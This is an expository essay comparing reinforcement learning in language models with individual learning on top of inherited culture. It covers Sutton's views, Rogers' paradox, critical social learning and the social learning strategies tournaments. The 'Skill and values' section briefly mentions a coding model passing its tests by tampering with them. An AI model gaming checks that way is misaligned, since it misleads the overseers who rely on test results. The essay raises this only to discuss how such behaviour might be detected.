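# Reinforcement learning as individual learning on top of inherited human culture

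## In what sense does a reinforcement learner learn alone?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a program changes its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it as a later stage of training. The model first learns to predict an enormous body of text that people wrote. Then, during RL, it makes its own attempts at tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and the score for each attempt changes what it will do next time.

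Biologists and anthropologists have long drawn a similar distinction between what animals and people learn from others and what they learn by trial and error. Trial and error can yield reliable information, but it takes time and sometimes causes injury. Copying is quicker and safer, but it misleads when the world has changed since the copied behaviour worked. If we apply this distinction to machines, human text is the culture a model inherits, and reward provides its individual experience. How far that experience can move a model's abilities and goals away from what it inherited depends first on how well the comparison holds.

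### The terms

*Social learning* means acquiring behaviour or information from other individuals or from what they leave behind, such as text. In one experiment, untrained female guppies swam for five days with fish that already used one of two equivalent routes to food. When the females were alone afterwards, they preferred the route their companions had used. *Asocial learning*, also called individual learning, means acquiring behaviour through one's own trial and error, as when a guppy swims about alone until it finds food.

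*Cultural evolution* is change over generations in what a population passes on by social learning. Suppose apprentices copy the hooks of whoever catches the most fish, and occasionally someone bends a hook differently. The hooks may improve for a century even if no maker can explain their final shape. According to Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cultural evolutionists build mathematical accounts of how such variants become more or less common over time.

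*Pretraining* means training a language model to predict human text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, 2025) explain that the result is a statistical model of long word sequences, which a program can use to work out which words are likely to come next. Suppose a recipe reads "whisk the egg whites until stiff", and the model, given all but the last word, assigns "stiff" a probability of 20 per cent. The training step adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "stiff" would get a slightly higher probability next time. After a vast number of such steps, the model has an *inherited prior*, meaning the dispositions and knowledge it has from human text before RL starts.

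RL runs in a loop of observation, action, reward and update. A model learning to program, for example, observes a description of the function it should write, and its action is to write the code. The reward is 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The update makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody shows the model the right code, whereas in pretraining the text always contains the right next word. Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main RL methods and won the 2024 Turing Award, described the loop to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues for a whole life (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025).

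Rewards often come late. A chess player finds out who has won only at the end, so many RL systems also learn a "value function", an estimate of the reward still to come. In Sutton's example, capturing a piece raises the estimate of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. A value function is different from *values* in the ordinary sense, which are the dispositions that determine what an agent pursues and refuses across situations. For example, a bookkeeper has such a value if she will not falsify an invoice, no matter who asks or how small the sum.

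### Text as inheritance, reward as experience

A newcomer to a trade learns what others in it already know, then corrects and extends that knowledge through practice. By analogy, a language model learns from human writing in pretraining and practises in RL. The order matters because RL can strengthen only what the model tries, and at first the model tries what pretraining has made likely. A model pretrained without any code would produce noise for a very long time before some output passed a test by luck.

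In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguished imitation, which passes knowledge between people whether or not it is true, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They placed models trained on text and images on the side of imitation, calling them "cultural technologies" comparable to writing and libraries. They placed RL systems nearer to innovation because such systems act, observe the results and adjust. The two processes depend on each other, since imitation saves each individual the work of discovery, but there would be nothing to pass on if nobody discovered anything.

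They tested the division with a task about tools. A participant has to draw a circle without a compass and may choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot works because its round bottom can be traced. In a separate part of the test, the participant chooses the object that goes best with a compass, and there the ruler is the right answer.

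| Scores reported by Yiu and colleagues | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (30) | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 (42) | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse at finding a new use than at matching familiar objects. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4, the best of them, trailed the adults by far more than chance would explain, but it trailed the children by only about nine points, which is less than two standard errors. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers, so Yiu and colleagues could not say whether its lead over the other models came from that tuning or from the images in its training.

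A second set of experiments, which bears more directly on RL, used a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, but language models that received the children's observations in words did not. Two standard RL algorithms did not do well either, although the experimenters had trained them beforehand on every kind of rule the machine could follow. So learning from consequences gives a system access to facts that are in no text, but it does not by itself enable the system to draw the right conclusion from a handful of trials, as a child can.

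Farrell and colleagues would object to the word "inheritance", because they see a large model as a means for some people to use what other people have recorded, not as an heir to a culture. They compare it to print and to a market price, which compresses a great deal of scattered knowledge into something usable but loses much of it. One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), uses the term "cultural technology" only for things that change the process of transmission itself, as writing and sound recording do. He and Farrell maintain this position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and call it a category error to think of large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

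That description suits pretraining well, because predicting text doesn't require the model to act in the world or be affected by the results. It suits RL less well, because the system's actions have consequences that change it. Farrell and colleagues allow for this difference in principle. They mention robots and other systems that try to find things out by acting, and judged in 2025 that these were all very far from human capacities. They also hold that individual people create new beliefs and values, which cultural technologies then spread. If RL ever did for a machine what experience does for those individuals, the machine would no longer fit their category. Whether it does is an empirical question that classification can't settle.

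### Patel and Sutton on the seal hunt

In their interview, Sutton and Patel disagreed about which kind of learning is the foundation. Patel, who had earlier interviewed the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, described Henrich's account of culture. To live in the Arctic, a person must know how to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat so that it does not poison anyone. Nobody could reason all of this out alone. People worked it out collectively over many generations, by a process that Patel thought might resemble RL, and each new hunter has to begin by imitating elders, perhaps adding a small adjustment.

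Sutton said that he thought about it the same way, and then called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Humans were animals before they had language, and he was more interested in what they share with other animals than in what sets them apart. A little earlier he had described language as a small veneer and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

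Sutton and Patel therefore agree that seal hunters imitate, but they disagree about whether culture or trial and error is the foundation of human learning. Sutton thinks it is trial and error, with culture added on top. A language model learns from text first and by trial and error afterwards, which he considers the wrong way to build a mind.

The first of his two main reasons came from infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy. They may want to make the sounds they hear, but nobody can show them the muscle movements. From this he claimed that no basic process of animal learning should be called imitation, which is too strong. Many songbirds learn their songs by imitation, and when experimenters disrupted one motor area in the brains of young zebra finches during lessons from an older bird, the finches failed to copy the song. Still, birdsong partly supports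 him, because a young bird copies the tune from its elder but has to find the movements that produce it by trial and error.

Sutton's second reason was a reply to Patel's suggestion that imitation gives a model an inherited prior, a reasonable first guess that is right some of the time and that experience can improve. Sutton argued that a prior is a hint about some truth, and that a system that only predicts text has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and nothing for the hint to be about. This argument has force against pretraining alone, but much less once RL follows, because the reward then defines success and the guesses that came from text can turn out right or wrong. Patel pressed the point by citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered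 mathematics closer to planning than to learning about the physical world.

His remaining argument was from history. He said that AI researchers could always start from human knowledge and scale up afterwards, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He thought this was because researchers become locked into the human knowledge, though he admitted that this explanation was speculation.

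Neither Patel nor Sutton has changed his position much. In the follow-up episode *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel described imitation learning as continuous with RL and complementary to it. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, its agents are meant to learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", though Sutton now credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

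### Who sets the task and the reward

Black rats in the forests of Palestine strip pine cones methodically and live on the seeds. When researchers gave cones to adult rats that had never seen one, the rats gnawed at them for three months without learning to strip them, and watching experienced rats did not help. They learned once they received a cone that another rat had partly stripped, which they could then practise on alone.

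A reinforcement learner is usually in the same position, because people choose its tasks and decide what counts as success. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary: winning for a chess program, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and for animals in general, avoiding pain and getting pleasure. Natural selection shaped what animals find painful or pleasant, but somebody has to specify a program's reward. The learner can then use the loop to find out how to get more of that reward, but not whether it was the right reward to pursue.

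The amount of human judgement in the reward varies. In RL from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the ratings drive the updates. The model makes its own attempts, but people's opinions determine how they are rewarded, and Yiu and colleagues remark that the method may itself count as cultural transmission. Farrell and colleagues put the number of people who supply such ratings in the tens of thousands. Verifiable rewards instead come from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a proof checker. People wrote the check, but its result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the attempt, and a model can pass by a method none of them had thought of. In the "era of experience" that Sutton and David Silver propose, more of the reward would come from consequences in the environment. A reinforcement learner therefore learns alone to the extent that its corrections come from the results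 of its actions rather than from people's opinions of them, even if people arranged much of the process beforehand.

Machines also blur the distinction between individual learning and inheritance, because a system could start with what its predecessor learned by trial and error, without needing any human text. Sutton pointed out that each human child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital system could learn once and serve as the starting point for the next. He expected this to matter much more than learning from people.

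"Inheritance" is also an imprecise comparison, because it describes where a model's content comes from better than it describes how people acquire culture. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that children do not learn to speak by predicting the internet word by word. It suggests instead, without experimental support at the time, that training a model resembles evolution more than childhood. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, add that children learn language through interaction, using sight, sound and touch together, while models take in vastly more material, nearly all of it text. Children also copy and experiment during the same period, whereas a model gets most of its culture in one block before it has done anything.

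### When people learn whom to copy

A deeper difficulty is that human social learning may run on reward too. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, proposed that people have no fixed rule such as "copy the majority". They learn from experience how much weight to give to what others do, just as they learn how much weight to give to anything else. The model's own example is a hunter who must choose between rabbit and deer. The expected value *Q* of hunting rabbit is

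*Q*(rabbit) = *s*<sub>rabbit</sub> × *w*<sub>rabbit</sub> + *s*<sub>others</sub> × *w*<sub>others</sub>

where each *s* describes the situation and each *w* is a learned weight. If 80 per cent of the neighbours hunt rabbit, *s*<sub>others</sub> is 0.8. The hunter computes the same sum for deer, tends to choose the higher value, and adjusts all the weights by the outcome. A hunter who follows the crowd and eats well comes to trust the crowd more. One who eats well after going against it comes to trust it less.

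The researchers tested this in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, 285 participants repeatedly chose between two colours, one of which was rewarded more often, while seeing what others had chosen. The majority favoured the better colour in one group and the worse colour in the other. Everyone then chose between two new colours with equal chances of reward. On the first such choice, 92 per cent of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of the second. A fifth experiment, with 388 people, tested whether this effect carried over to an unrelated task. Participants estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their estimate after seeing another person's. Those with good experience of majorities moved further towards the other estimate, by a median of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for those with bad experience.

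The sixth experiment tested whether people learn from social and non-social cues through the same process. When two cues predict the same reward, a single learning process divides the credit between them, so each gets less than it would alone. Schultner and colleagues found this competition between a colour and other people's choices, as one would expect if the process is shared.

The result is limited, partly because the tasks were deliberately artificial. Many participants also evidently trusted majorities before the experiments began, and reward adjusted that trust. The 92 per cent figure is 42 points above an even split, while the 30 per cent figure is only 20 points below it, and the fitted model includes a starting weight that lets people favour the majority from the outset. The experiments do not show where this trust came from. In computer simulations, agents that started without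 it learned to copy majorities and successful individuals when doing so earned rewards. Reward could therefore be the origin of people's trust in majorities, but the simulations do not establish that it was.

A less artificial study is consistent with this. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025) had 128 people search a field in the video game Minecraft for hidden rewards, alone or in groups of four. In some fields the rewards were clustered, so another player's find was a useful clue, and in others they were placed at random. In the model that best predicted the players' moves, both how players searched and how much they learned from others depended on their own success.

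"Social" and "asocial" therefore describe two sources of information rather than two learning rules, one for copying and one for reward. A single rule may draw on both sources. More RL need not mean less human influence on a model, because a model rewarded for correct answers may learn that it does best by looking things up in what people have written, and may also learn which writers to rely on.

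### Skill and values

The claim that RL can take a system beyond human skill is separate from the claim that RL can replace the values a system took from human text. Sutton's chess example shows the difference. A program that learns from its own games may find moves no master would have played, but its aim is still the one people gave it, to win at a game people invented. RL might also change what a system is willing to do while it stays worse than a competent person at the work itself.

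Patel and Sutton touched on the second claim near the end of their conversation. Patel thought people should treat AI somewhat as parents treat children. He thought parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but should try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. He accepted that people try to teach children general principles, but expected the children to still come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

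The claims also need different evidence. For skill, it is enough that a system outperforms the best people on a measure they accept. Testing the claim about values requires cases where the reward conflicts with an inherited norm, such as when a coding model could pass its tests by tampering with them. A high score doesn't show which one the model followed, since honest work and tampering may earn the same reward.

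## Why can copying leave a population no better off?

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) showed that a species that can copy does not necessarily do better than one that can't, even though a copier benefits from someone else's discovery without the work of making it. Alan Rogers, an anthropologist, was writing about a dispute over how far biology limits culture. One side argued that natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture if culture tended to lower *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to have. On that view, whatever people learn from each other should tend to raise fitness. Rogers tested the argument on an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", whose members either copy or find things out for themselves.

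### Cheap copies of old information

Snerdwumps live in an environment that occasionally changes, and each change makes a different behaviour the right one. Individual learners find out what works now, but the learning itself lowers their fitness somewhat. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, and copying lowers their fitness little or not at all. Young snerdwumps inherit their parent's way of learning, so the way that yields more offspring becomes more common.

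When copiers are rare, almost everyone they copy is an individual learner, so their information is only one generation old. As copiers spread, more of them copy other copiers, and the information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment, and eventually the whole population would be doing something that no longer worked. Copiers therefore do better than individual learners when they are rare and worse when they are very common. Their share of the population grows until the two kinds do equally well.

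An individual learner's fitness does not depend on what anyone else does, so at equilibrium it is the same as it was before the first copier appeared. Copiers have the same fitness as individual learners at equilibrium, so the population's average fitness is also unchanged. Later researchers called this result *Rogers' paradox* because it conflicts with the common belief that culture explains the success of the human species.

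The cultural evolutionist Alex Mesoudi works through a version with simple numbers in *Model 18*, one of a series of programming tutorials. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1 and gains another 1 for behaving correctly. An individual learner finds the right behaviour with probability *p* = 0.5 and pays 0.2 whether it succeeds or not, so its expected fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Copying is free. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability *v* = 0.9, and a change makes all earlier behaviour wrong. (The tutorial's opening text calls *v* the chance of change, but its code and formulas treat it as the chance of no change.)

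Let *q* be the share of copiers. A copier happens to pick an individual learner with probability 1 − *q*, and then its information is one generation old. With probability *q*(1 − *q*) it picks a copier who had picked an individual learner, and the information is two generations old. In general the information is *n* generations old with probability *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>(1 − *q*). It was right to begin with in a fraction *p* of cases, and the chance that nothing has changed since is *v*<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding up all the possible ages, as Rogers did, gives a copier's expected success *s*:

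*s* = *v*(1 − *q*)*p* / (1 − *vq*)

Copiers and individual learners do equally well when 1 + *s* = 1.3. Solving for *q* gives about 0.83, so five in six individuals are copiers, and their information is six generations old on average. The table applies the same formula to other shares of copiers.

| Share of copiers | Share of population behaving correctly | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner | Average fitness |
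|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 56% | 44% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| 83% | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 17% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

At the equilibrium, only a third of the population behaves correctly, compared with half before copying began. The benefit of doing less individual learning exactly offsets the loss of knowledge. The population would do best with about 56 per cent copiers, but at that point a copier still does better than an individual learner, so copiers keep spreading until the population's gain is gone. Mesoudi compares copiers to birds that follow others to food instead of looking for it.

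These figures are expected values, which average the effect of a rare event over all generations. In a simulation, the environment may stay the same for many generations while copiers multiply, and then a single change makes them all wrong at once. When Mesoudi simulated 10,000 individuals, the share of copiers fluctuated around 0.8, and average fitness was sometimes above 1.3 and sometimes below it. With the learning cost at 0.1, copiers made up only about 56 per cent of the population. In an environment that never changed, copiers took over almost completely and average fitness did rise, because the information they copied never went out of date.

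Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless. He argued that if culture does raise human fitness, the reason must be something missing from his model. Most later work on the paradox looks for that missing feature.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

The most obviously unrealistic assumption is that each individual learns in only one way. Because of this assumption, an individual learner in the worked example gets 1.3 however many copiers there are. As long as some individual learners survive, competition brings the copiers to 1.3 as well.

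Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that copying does raise average fitness if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. It can make learning easier by providing a better starting point. Someone who starts with a neighbour's bread recipe needs fewer attempts to bake a good loaf in her own oven than someone who starts with only flour and water. Copying can also make learning more accurate, as with Boyd and Richerson's "selective learners", described by Ehn and Laland (2012) in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*. These learners look for themselves first and copy someone if the evidence is unclear. The judgements they make themselves are right more often because they use them only when the evidence is clear.

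Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, reversed that order. Their *critical social learner* copies first and turns to trial and error only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose a whole population learns like this, with the same numbers as before, and let *s* now be the share who end up behaving correctly. A newcomer's copy is right with probability *vs*. If it is wrong, the newcomer tries alone and succeeds with probability *p*. When the share has settled down,

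*s* = *vs* + (1 − *vs*)*p*, and therefore *s* = *p* / (1 − *v* + *vp*)

This comes to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Only about 18 per cent of copies fail, so the average learner loses less than 0.04 in fitness to trial and error, and average fitness is about 1.87 instead of 1.3. The formula in *Model 18* gives a slightly lower figure, 1.85, because it includes trial and error only when the environment has changed, but a copy can also fail because the person copied was wrong.

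Critical learners also do better as they become more common, because they leave more correct behaviour for each other to copy. By the same calculation, the first critical learner in a population of individual learners has a fitness of about 1.6, and this rises towards 1.87 as critical learners spread. Enquist and colleagues found that once critical learning is established, a rare alternative can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying reduces fitness much more than trial and error does. The success rate of trial and error made little difference.

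### When copiers live together

In Rogers' model, copiers could copy anyone in the population. Real animals and people learn mostly from those around them, and this can make the paradox worse. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, one to a cell. In the basic version, the environment was the same everywhere and had a one-in-ten chance of changing at each step, and individual learners always found the right behaviour. When copiers could copy anyone and offspring could settle anywhere, the results were close to Rogers'. When copying and settling were both limited to the eight neighbouring cells, copiers sometimes took over almost the entire grid, and average fitness fell below that of a population that never copied.

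This happens because copiers spread at the borders of their territory. A copier next to an individual learner gets fresh information without having to learn it individually, so it has more offspring than its neighbour. Further inside the territory, copiers can only copy each other's outdated behaviour and do very badly, but no individual learners are nearby to replace them. If a mutation produces one, the copiers around it immediately benefit from what it learns and have more offspring than it does. In a version where low fitness also made individuals more likely to die, the population shrank, and under some conditions it died out. Where the offspring settled mattered most. When copying was local but offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as when both were unrestricted.

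Rendell and colleagues also found conditions in which pure copying raised average fitness. There had to be few ways of being wrong, so that a poor copy was often nearly right, and trial and error had to greatly reduce fitness. Young individuals also had to adopt their parents' behaviour before leaving home. Successful parents had more offspring, which left more good behaviour in the neighbourhood for others to copy. They suggest decorating pottery as a possible real case, because a beginner may struggle to produce a pleasing design alone but nearly all existing designs are good enough.

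Critical learners also raised average fitness on the grid, as long as conditions were the same everywhere. When conditions differed from cell to cell, copying a neighbour was more likely to fail, and critical learners often incurred the fitness penalties of both kinds of learning. In these conditions, learners who tried learning on their own first and copied only if that failed did better across a wide range of penalties.

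### When knowledge accumulates

All these models treat a behaviour as a single answer to a single problem, but people improve what they inherit. Ehn and Laland therefore gave each behaviour levels of refinement. A plain rock works as a simple axe, a sharpened rock is better, and a sharpened rock with a hole and a handle is better still. Each level builds on the one below, and a more refined tool is harder to copy in full.

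Rogers' paradox returned. Pure copiers lose some refinements through copying errors and never add any, so if everyone copied there would eventually be nothing left to copy. Critical learning, which had solved the paradox in the simpler models, did not always solve it here. When every refinement added the same amount to fitness, critical learning didn't evolve at all. A round of trial and error then adds as much to the fitness of someone who has copied an excellent axe as to that of someone who has copied a poor one, so there is no point in checking which one you have. Learners did better by copying and then always experimenting, a strategy Ehn and Laland call "individual refinement". In their comparisons, individual refiners raised average fitness and accumulated more knowledge than any other kind of learner.

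Checking became worthwhile when each further refinement added less than the last, an assumption Ehn and Laland consider more realistic. The outcome then depended on the learner's standard, the level of refinement at which it stopped improving. In one of their examples, learners satisfied with the first level lost fitness as they became more common, so the paradox remained. Competition between individuals favoured a standard of three levels, although the population would have done best with six. Someone who goes on improving an axe does all the extra work, while everyone who copies the result shares the benefit, so individuals stop earlier than is best for the group. The same conflict between individual and group interests explains why copiers in Rogers' model spread beyond the share at which the population does best.

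### Knowing that a copy has failed

Critical learning works only if the learner can recognise a bad copy. Rendell and colleagues explicitly assume that learners can know a behaviour does not suit the environment without knowing which behaviour would. A learner without this ability could only guess when to try again. It would copy some of the time and learn individually the rest, and competition between learners that guess at different rates would bring the population in the worked example back to an average of 1.3.

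The test does not have to be very good, though. Suppose it never rejects a correct copy and rejects an incorrect one with probability *d*. The share behaving correctly is then *dp* / (1 − *v* + *vdp*). Average fitness is about 1.74 if the test rejects half of the incorrect copies, and 1.33 if it rejects a tenth, which is still slightly more than individual learning alone gives.

Only some inherited knowledge comes with a test of this kind. If a language model has picked up an outdated programming habit from human text, RL can expose it, because the code fails its unit tests. Human text also contains a lot of advice about fairness, privacy and keeping one's word, but no automatic check shows whether following that advice has worked.

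*The experimental evolution of human culture* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2022) reports an experiment that shows how people copy when they have no direct test. It recruited 4,800 people online to make decisions for the members of 180 simulated populations, each with 40 members and lasting 40 generations. Participants judged whether a display of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow ones, and the correct answer switched every ten generations. Individual learners saw the dots for one second, which was enough for people in a pilot study to answer correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. Copiers saw only earlier participants' decisions. A correct answer raised the simulated individual's chances of leaving offspring, and looking at the dots lowered them. Offspring inherited their parent's way of learning.

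Morgan and colleagues showed some copiers the decision of one person from the previous generation, others all 40 decisions from that generation, and others all 120 decisions from the previous three generations. In two further versions, copiers who saw 40 or 120 decisions could also pay to look at the dots. The accuracy figures below cover only copiers who relied on other people's decisions.

| What copiers saw | Accuracy just after a change | Accuracy long after a change | Fall in the share of copiers after a change |
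|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 29% | 70% | 16 points |
| 40 people | 11% | 90% | 46 points |
| 120 people | 11% | 89% | 46 points |
| 40 people, with the option to look | 19% | 93% | 34 points |
| 120 people, with the option to look | 21% | 93% | 36 points |

Seeing more people helped participants while the environment was stable but hurt them when it changed, because most of them followed the majority very closely. Copiers who saw only one person went against that person in 14 per cent of trials. They were usually wrong to do so, but as a result some of them already had the right answer when the colours switched.

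The option to look reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the first generation after a change, the typical participant paid to look only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The people they could copy still agreed with each other, so nothing suggested that the agreed answer was now wrong. One generation later, when disagreement had begun to appear, the rate rose to 15 per cent among those who saw 40 decisions. Disagreement among others was their only clue, because they received no feedback between trials, unlike the participants in the experiments by Schultner and colleagues, who could learn from their rewards how far to trust a majority. Forty per cent of participants never paid to look, while 10 per cent did so in most of the trials where they could.

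Morgan and colleagues conclude that critical learning is useful to people in a changing environment, and the smaller falls in the last two rows of the table support this conclusion. The experiment is weaker evidence about Rogers' paradox, because copying could spread in every population, so there was no population without it for comparison. Outside the laboratory, people also benefit from copying those they see succeed and from improving on what they copy. The task allowed neither, because participants could not see who had been successful and there were only two possible answers.

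## When does copying beat trial and error?

Rogers and those who built on his model compared only a few simple ways of learning. To test many more, a group that included Boyd, Enquist and Laland held an open competition, inspired by Robert Axelrod's 1980s tournaments on cooperation. They offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports that the best entries learned almost entirely by copying, even though copying was prone to error and took just as long as trial and error. Neither the organisers nor their panel of experts had expected this.

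### The tournament

Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents living in populations of 100. The agents had 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were low, a few were high, and each had a small chance of changing every round. Mathematicians call this a "restless multi-armed bandit", because it is like choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose average winnings change over time.

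In every round an agent chose one of three moves.

| Move | What it represents | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Innovate | Trial and error | A random behaviour it did not know, with the exact payoff |
| Observe | Copying | A behaviour another agent is performing, with an estimate of the payoff |
| Exploit | Using what it knows | The current payoff of a behaviour it has already learned |

Agents earned payoffs only by playing Exploit, so an agent gave up a round's earnings whichever way it learned. Observe was the less reliable way to learn because its payoff estimates were inexact and, in the first stage, it returned the wrong behaviour 5 per cent of the time.

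Agents had a one-in-fifty chance of dying each round, and a newborn replaced each one that died. Agents with higher average earnings over their lives were more likely to be the parent, and the newborn usually inherited its parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. In the first stage, every entry played every other in pairs. The ten best then competed all together under a wide range of conditions.

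First-stage scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. Rendell and colleagues fitted a statistical model with five predictors, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Two predictors had more than twice the weight of any other. Strategies scored higher when Observe made up a larger share of their learning moves, and lower when their agents varied more in how long they learned before first using Exploit, because some agents waited far too long. Spending more time on learning of either kind also lowered the score. Successful strategies learned little, and mostly when falling payoffs showed that the environment had changed.

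The winner of both stages was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap of Queen's University in Canada. (Lillicrap later worked on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human games, according to DeepMind (2017).) Its agents could use Innovate only in the founding generation of a simulation, as Fogarty, Rendell and Laland (2012) explain in *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*. They also trusted information less as it got older. If a behaviour had a payoff of *w* when an agent last checked, *i* rounds ago, the agent now expected

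*w*(1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup> + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup>)

where *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round and *m* is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. The term (1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup> is the chance that nothing has changed since. Suppose a behaviour paid 20 ten rounds ago, the average is 5 and *p* is 0.05. There is a 60 per cent chance that it still pays 20, so the agent expects about 14, and a behaviour that paid 15 a moment ago is the better choice.

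Agents estimated *p* from their own experience, by counting how often the payoffs of behaviours they knew had changed. The runner-up used the same formula, but only *discountmachine* also estimated whether learning more would earn more than continuing to use what it knew. *SpyNWork* ignored everything older than 25 rounds, however fast the environment was changing, and came 34th in the first stage. Another entry with a fixed rule came third in that stage, so a flexible estimate was helpful but not essential.

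### Why copying won

Another disadvantage of Observe was that 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage added no new behaviour, nearly always because the agent already knew the one it saw. Copying still won because agents earned payoffs only by performing behaviours, so they performed the best ones they knew. Observers therefore saw a selection that already excluded most of the poor behaviours.

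The value of this selection can be calculated from the payoffs, which followed an exponential distribution. If their average is 10, a behaviour found by Innovate is worth 10 on average, the better of two such behaviours 15, and the best of five about 23. An agent using Innovate would need around ten rounds to find one that good, while an agent using Observe might get it in one. *Why Copy Others?* describes the two kinds of learning as equally costly because each took one round, but *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (2015) supposes that Innovate was in effect more costly. The calculation supports that view if cost means the time needed to find something good.

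The organisers tested this explanation by changing the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from the selection, and copying then did poorly. When the organisers made the payoff estimates useless, copying still did well, because the agents that copiers watched had already made the choice. They also rewrote *discountmachine* to learn only by Innovate, and it came last among the ten finalists. When the two versions competed directly, the rewritten one could establish itself only if each payoff had a 50 per cent chance of changing in every round.

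### When everybody copies

When the tournament's organisers ran simulations in which every agent used the same strategy, the higher a finalist had ranked, the less its agents tended to earn. Some lower-ranked strategies earned more on their own than agents did when all ten finalists competed. Pure copiers could invade populations that mixed copying with trial and error and take over almost completely, whereas some individual learners survive at Rogers' equilibrium.

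Populations of pure copiers could keep their earnings high partly because copying errors brought in new behaviours. An agent that misread what it saw acquired a random behaviour, which was occasionally a good one. Without such errors, these populations could no longer keep their earnings high, but *discountmachine* still came first in the mixed contests because its rivals kept making discoveries it could copy.

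In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) used the same simulations to count how many behaviours at least one agent in a population knew, and how many at least one agent was performing. Populations that copied more knew more behaviours but performed fewer. Once copying made up more than about 70 per cent of learning, the population usually knew all 100 behaviours, but most agents performed the same one or two. Knowledge of a behaviour could last for hundreds of generations because other agents copied it before its discoverer died. The behaviours in use changed quickly because agents switched to another one they knew as soon as their current one yielded less than expected.

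These results are correlations across simulations with different conditions, but based on further simulations with a single strategy and 10,000 possible behaviours, the researchers thought copying was probably a cause. However, if agents only copied and never made a mistake, the population's knowledge fell to almost nothing.

A second tournament, with 51 entries, added a fourth move called Refine, which improved a behaviour the agent already knew. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, report that Cownden and Lillicrap won again. Everyone earned more in a population with refined behaviours, but refining seldom left the agent that did it better off, because it gave up a round's earnings and others shared the benefit, as with Ehn and Laland's axes. The winning strategy refined only under restricted conditions and stopped when it estimated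 that the behaviours around it were already highly refined. At that point, even a simple strategy that copied once and repeated that behaviour for life could invade a population of selective refiners, because almost anything it copied was good and it spent no more time learning.

### People copy less than would pay them

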